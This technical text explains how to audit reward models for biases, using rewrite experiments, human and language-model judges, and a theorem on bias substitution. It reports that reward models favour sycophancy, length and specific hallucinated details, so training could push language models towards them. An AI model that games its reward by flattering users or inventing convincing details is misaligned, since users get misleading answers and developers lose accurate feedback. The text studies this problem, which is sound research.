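An estimate from existing responses can be fairly compared with a rewrite estimate only if both cover the same responses. Gui and Veitch's estimand and the treated-text version of Lin and colleagues' estimand should be compared with a rewrite estimate of the ATT, and the other methods with a rewrite estimate of the ATE. If the results disagree, the auditor can recalculate both using only responses with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If the gap disappears, it came from responses without real counterparts,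 where adjustment was extrapolating. If it remains, the auditor should check the rewrites for side effects and add any suspected confounder, such as the number of steps, to the adjustment. Whichever estimate then changes had the problem, though both may change.

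## From a measured effect to a claim about bias or training

Suppose that adjustment and rewriting both give an estimate that a list adds two points to the score of a how-to answer. The auditor then knows how the reward model behaves, but not whether that behavior is wrong. People following instructions may find a list easier to use, in which case a reward model that gave lists no credit would be faulty. To call the effect a bias, the auditor needs a standard for how much the attribute should change the score. To predict the effect in training, the auditor also needs to know which responses the reward model will score as training proceeds.

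### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same pairs of responses to reward models and people. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each question and made each pair by double rewriting, as in RATE, first strengthening the feature and then weakening it.

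Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Let Δsᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair i. Let hᵢ be 1 if the majority preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 if it preferred the other. With 1(·) equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the two measures are

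skew = (1/N) Σ 1(Δsᵢ > 0)

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1(Δsᵢ > 0) − hᵢ|.

A skew above 50% is not a fault in itself. Ideally the skew would be close to the share of pairs in which people prefer the same version, and miscalibration would be zero.

Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Their strongest preference was for structure, at 89.5%, but people preferred structured responses just as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. An auditor who treated the models' strongest preference as their worst bias would have picked structure, the feature on which the models and people agreed most.

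An effect near zero can also be a bias. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which looks like indifference, but people preferred it in only 20.9%. Similar rates don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. If both had independently chosen it half the time, they would have disagreed on 50%.

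The human standard is itself noisy. Among pairs with a clear majority, Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness but only 71.9% for length, which implies that about 16% of the votes on length were unanimous. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the option to vote for a tie makes unanimity rarer here. Miscalibration on length therefore partly reflects pairs on which people had no clear preference. The overall rate at which people chose the longer version, 33.7% (30 of 89 pairs), is more reliable, because indifferent judges would be very unlikely to produce a rate that low.

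Some of the pairs also raise questions about the rewriting. In the printed example for vagueness, the specific answer is prose and the vague one is a series of headed points, so the reward models' preference for structure may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, since people and reward models would be unlikely to have such a strong preference between two equally structured responses. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the figures for structure describe a different contrast.

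Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models to give lower scores to each feature, which reduced the skew for all five. Miscalibration fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases could be due to chance, but an increase is what one would expect, because the original models had not preferred these features more often than people did.

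### A language model as the standard

Collecting three human judgements for each of 100 pairs is feasible, but a search through hundreds of candidate attributes needs far more. Wang and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. They counted an attribute as a bias if the reward model scored the version with the attribute higher on average and the judge preferred that version in fewer than half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a preference. Of the 17 attributes in their final list, 10 met both conditions at the 1% significance level.

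Wang and colleagues' clearest example concerns questions about events that never happened. Their search had found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from officials, which suggested a more general preference for invented detail. To test this, they wrote an attribute by hand that asked for specific hallucinated details that were "not overtly wrong", and told the rewriter not to change whether the response answered or refused. The invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average (95% margin 0.51), which corresponds to a preference of about 93% under the Bradley–Terry model. The judge preferred the version with these details in only 15.6% of pairs.

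For this attribute, a capable language model may be a better standard than a crowdworker. Someone who doesn't check the facts could easily prefer the more detailed account, and Wang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. People's preferences are a reasonable standard for whether an answer is pleasant to read, but judging its accuracy requires checking the facts.

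A model judge may do worse on sycophancy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. With such a judge, a reward model that strongly favoured flattery would not count as biased, because the judge would favour flattery too. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and shares human values. They also removed by hand any candidates that people would not find undesirable, which eliminates false alarms but does not reveal biases that the reward model and the judge share.

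Wang and colleagues note that their method can compare any two models, even if neither is better than the other. The rule therefore identifies only a disagreement, and the auditor has to argue separately that the judge is right. The auditor can support that argument by comparing the judge with people on 100 pairs per attribute before using it on thousands.

He and colleagues used a different standard when they looked for biases to correct. They found behaviours that raise a reward model's score and kept those that seemed unrelated to the substance of a response. Redundant spaces are easy to judge by this standard, but lists are not, because they are part of the substance in some answers and decoration in others.

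### Points, standard deviations and win rates

The auditor also has to choose a scale for the effect, and this choice can change its sign. Suppose that adding an attribute to 100 responses raises the scores of 70 by 0.1 and lowers the scores of the other 30 by 1.0. The version with the attribute wins 70% of the comparisons, but the mean score change is (70 × 0.1 − 30 × 1.0) / 100 = −0.23. The average Bradley–Terry probability of preferring that version is 0.7 × σ(0.1) + 0.3 × σ(−1.0), or about 45%.

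The right number depends on how a developer uses the scores. A system that generates both versions and keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the attribute 70% of the time, because the size of the difference between the scores doesn't matter. Reinforcement learning on the raw scores pushes weakly towards the attribute on 70 prompts and strongly against it on 30, so a language model that can't tell the two groups of prompts apart would learn to avoid the attribute.

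Wang and colleagues' rule combines a mean from the reward model with a win rate from the judge, which can create a disagreement where none exists. Reversing the signs in the example, so that 70 responses lose 0.1 and 30 gain 1.0, gives a mean of +0.23 and a win rate of 30%. If one model with these scores served as both reward model and judge, it would count as biased by its own standard. The gap for hallucinated details is probably too large for this to explain, but for weaker effects an auditor should report the win rate for both models.

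Raw points are hard to compare across reward models. In the earlier examples, ArmoRM's scores for forum answers ranged from about 0.11 to 0.17, and FsfairX's scores for film reviews from −8 to −5. The Bradley–Terry model gives a point a fixed meaning in principle, but only for reward models trained with it. Even then, an overconfident reward model will spread its scores too widely.

Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the scores removes the units, but the auditor has to choose which standard deviation to use. The table applies four scales to the ATE of 0.5 in the list example. It then repeats the calculation after two changes to the scores that preserve the direction of every preference between answers to the same prompt.

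| Scale | Original scores | All scores multiplied by 10 | 10 points added to every how-to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviations over all responses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviations within each kind of prompt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Win rate of the version with a list | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overall standard deviation includes the arbitrary offset between how-to answers and opinions, so a larger offset makes the effect of a list look smaller. The standard deviation within prompts excludes this offset but still depends on how varied the responses are, so auditors should compare reward models on the same set of responses. Win rates are the easiest to compare, but they ignore the size of the effect, so a reward model that adds a thousandth of a point for every list would have a win rate of 100%.

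Raw points still matter for training. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference policy, the language model as it was before this training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different language models, and win rates won't show the difference. If the algorithm standardises scores within each prompt, as GRPO does, the effect in within-prompt standard deviations is more relevant.

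### Responses before and after training

With this penalty, the best possible result of training has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives response y to prompt x, and π* is the same probability after training. Training makes each response more or less likely according to its score, so the responses that an auditor sampled before training no longer represent what the language model produces.

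In the list example, suppose that β is 1 and that the language model uses a list in 80% of its answers to any how-to prompt and 20% of its answers to any opinion prompt. A list adds two points to a how-to answer, so training multiplies the odds of a list in those answers by e², or about 7.4. A list takes one point from an opinion answer, so training multiplies the odds there by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

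| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| How-to answers with a list | 80% | 97% |
| Opinions with a list | 20% | 8% |
| ATT | 1.4 | 1.76 |
| ATU | −0.4 | −0.90 |
| ATE | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reward model and the effect of a list on each kind of answer stay the same throughout. The ATU more than doubles in size because, after training, nearly every answer that benefits from a list has one, so the untreated group is mostly opinions. A developer who used the original ATU to predict the drop in reward from adding lists to the remaining responses would underestimate it by more than half. In a real training run, the effects within each kind of prompt could change too.

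To predict how common an attribute will become, an auditor may need the alternative definition of bias strength that Wang and colleagues set aside, the naive difference within each prompt. For responses sampled from a policy π, it is

The average difference in reward between responses with the attribute (W = 1) and responses without it (W = 0) is E over prompts x of ( E[R(x, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(x, Y) | W = 0] ), where the response Y is drawn from π(· | x).

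The difference E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0] is the rate at which the log odds of the attribute initially change as the weight on the reward, η = 1/β, rises from zero. This follows from the formula for π*, under which the probability of a response with the attribute is proportional to the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(ηR(x, y)) over all such responses. At η = 0, the logarithm of that sum changes at a rate equal to the mean score of those responses. The same holds for responses without the attribute, so the log odds change at a rate equal to the difference between the two means.

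In the earlier example about a failed job application, optimism itself added 0.5 points, but optimistic replies scored 2.1 points higher because most of them were also warm. Half of the 100 replies were optimistic. If training with β = 1 started from those replies, the formula predicts that 87% of replies would become optimistic, while a prediction based on the isolated effect of 0.5 would be 62%. The difference between the groups would also shrink from 2.1 to about 1.6 during training, as warm replies became more common among those without optimism. The policy-sample definition therefore predicts the spread of optimism better, while the rewrite estimand shows that optimism is not the main cause.

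Neither estimand is enough to predict how far training would spread a very rare attribute. No sampled response contained triple spaces, so their policy-sample difference is undefined. Their rewrite effect is 2.37 points on conspiracy prompts, but how far they would spread also depends on β. If one response in a million has them, the formula raises this to about 11 in a million with β = 1 and to nearly all responses with β = 0.1. In an actual training run, the model learns only from the responses it samples, which may never include triple spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not learn the biases they found, but they consider the biases worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which will emerge.

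An auditor can approximate the later population of responses without a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues suggest sampling many responses to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one, or running a short period of reinforcement learning. Repeating the rewrite audit on those responses would show whether the effect of the attribute still holds.

### Whether correcting one bias has worked

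A developer who accepts that an effect is a bias will usually try to remove it and audit the reward model again. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the second audit can't always show whether the correction helped. They study corrections that reduce a reward model's reliance on one feature, such as length, as measured on the audit's prompts and responses. They compare the language models that training would produce with and without the correction. A correction succeeds if the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. If the true reward rises but another spurious feature changes, they call the outcome contaminated success. If the true reward does not rise and another spurious feature changes, they call it bias substitution. If the true reward falls without any such change, they call it overcorrection.

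The theorem covers every measure that depends only on how the score before the correction, the score after it, the true reward and the features are jointly distributed over the audit's prompts and responses. These measures include ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations between reward and length. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases in which all these measures are identical but the four outcomes differ. Even an auditor who knew the true reward of every response in the audit could not tell the cases apart.

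In their construction, a response has three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, and the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data. The four cases differ only in how the features are correlated in the reference policy. The table shows the results for β = 1. The proof leaves one of the correlations open within a range, and the table uses 0.25.

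| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing a reward for length improves accuracy when longer responses tend to be less accurate, and lowers it when they tend to be more accurate.

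The case labelled bias substitution does not fit its name well, because confidence falls along with length instead of replacing it. It still meets the definition, which counts a change in either direction. The weakness is limited to the example, since reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence would make confidence rise and leave the proof intact.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild for a result of this kind. The scores and features must be bounded, no feature may be redundant, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum given by the formula for π*, which real runs seldom do. More importantly, it proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also requires the audit's responses to have a different distribution from the reference policy's. If the distributions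 match and β is known, an auditor can weight each audited response by exp(R/β) to estimate what the trained model will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

The theorem applies to a rewrite audit on a fixed set of responses. The formal class doesn't record which texts are counterparts, but the mean score change can be calculated without that information, because it equals the mean score of all the versions with the attribute minus the mean score of all the versions without it. The reward model is also the same in all four cases of the construction, so a given rewriter working from the same originals would produce the same texts and the same scores in each. With a perfect rewriter that increased length by one unit, the audit would measure an effect of 1 before the correction and 0 after it in every case. Both results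 would be right, but they wouldn't show whether training on the corrected reward model improves accuracy.

The theorem leaves the measured effect intact as a description of the reward model, but it rules out inferring from "length no longer affects the score" that training will now produce better answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that, to identify the outcome, it is enough to measure the true reward and the other spurious features in the language models trained before and after the correction. This result is close to a restatement of the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has direct access to the true reward.

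They tested the idea by training a small Llama model with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of length. Between no penalty and the largest penalty, mean response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

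A rewrite audit could have given some warning here. Hedges such as "I may be wrong, but" make a response longer. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting six tokens of hedging gains about half a point. An auditor who had the rewriter remove hedges and let the response get shorter would find that the penalised reward favours confident answers more than the original reward did. An auditor who kept the length fixed would find no difference. The audit therefore has to include the right second attribute and allow length to change, but the theorem does not show which attribute to choose.

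Lamparth and colleagues also reassessed a published method that adjusts already computed scores for length. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Within prompts, however, four of the models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of those the link between reward and length was stronger than before the correction. Choosing the best of several responses involves comparing responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure overstated how well the correction worked. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough about other features of the trained language model to establish success as Lamparth and colleagues define it.

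### A complete audit claim

The claim that "reward models are biased towards length" omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the result or repeat the test. The length comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues supports a more precise claim. GPT-4o lengthened its own answers to Chatbot Arena questions under the instruction to "make it longer, but change *nothing* else", then shortened them again under the matching instruction. Four reward models trained on Skywork data scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, whereas a majority of three crowdworkers preferred it in 33.7%.
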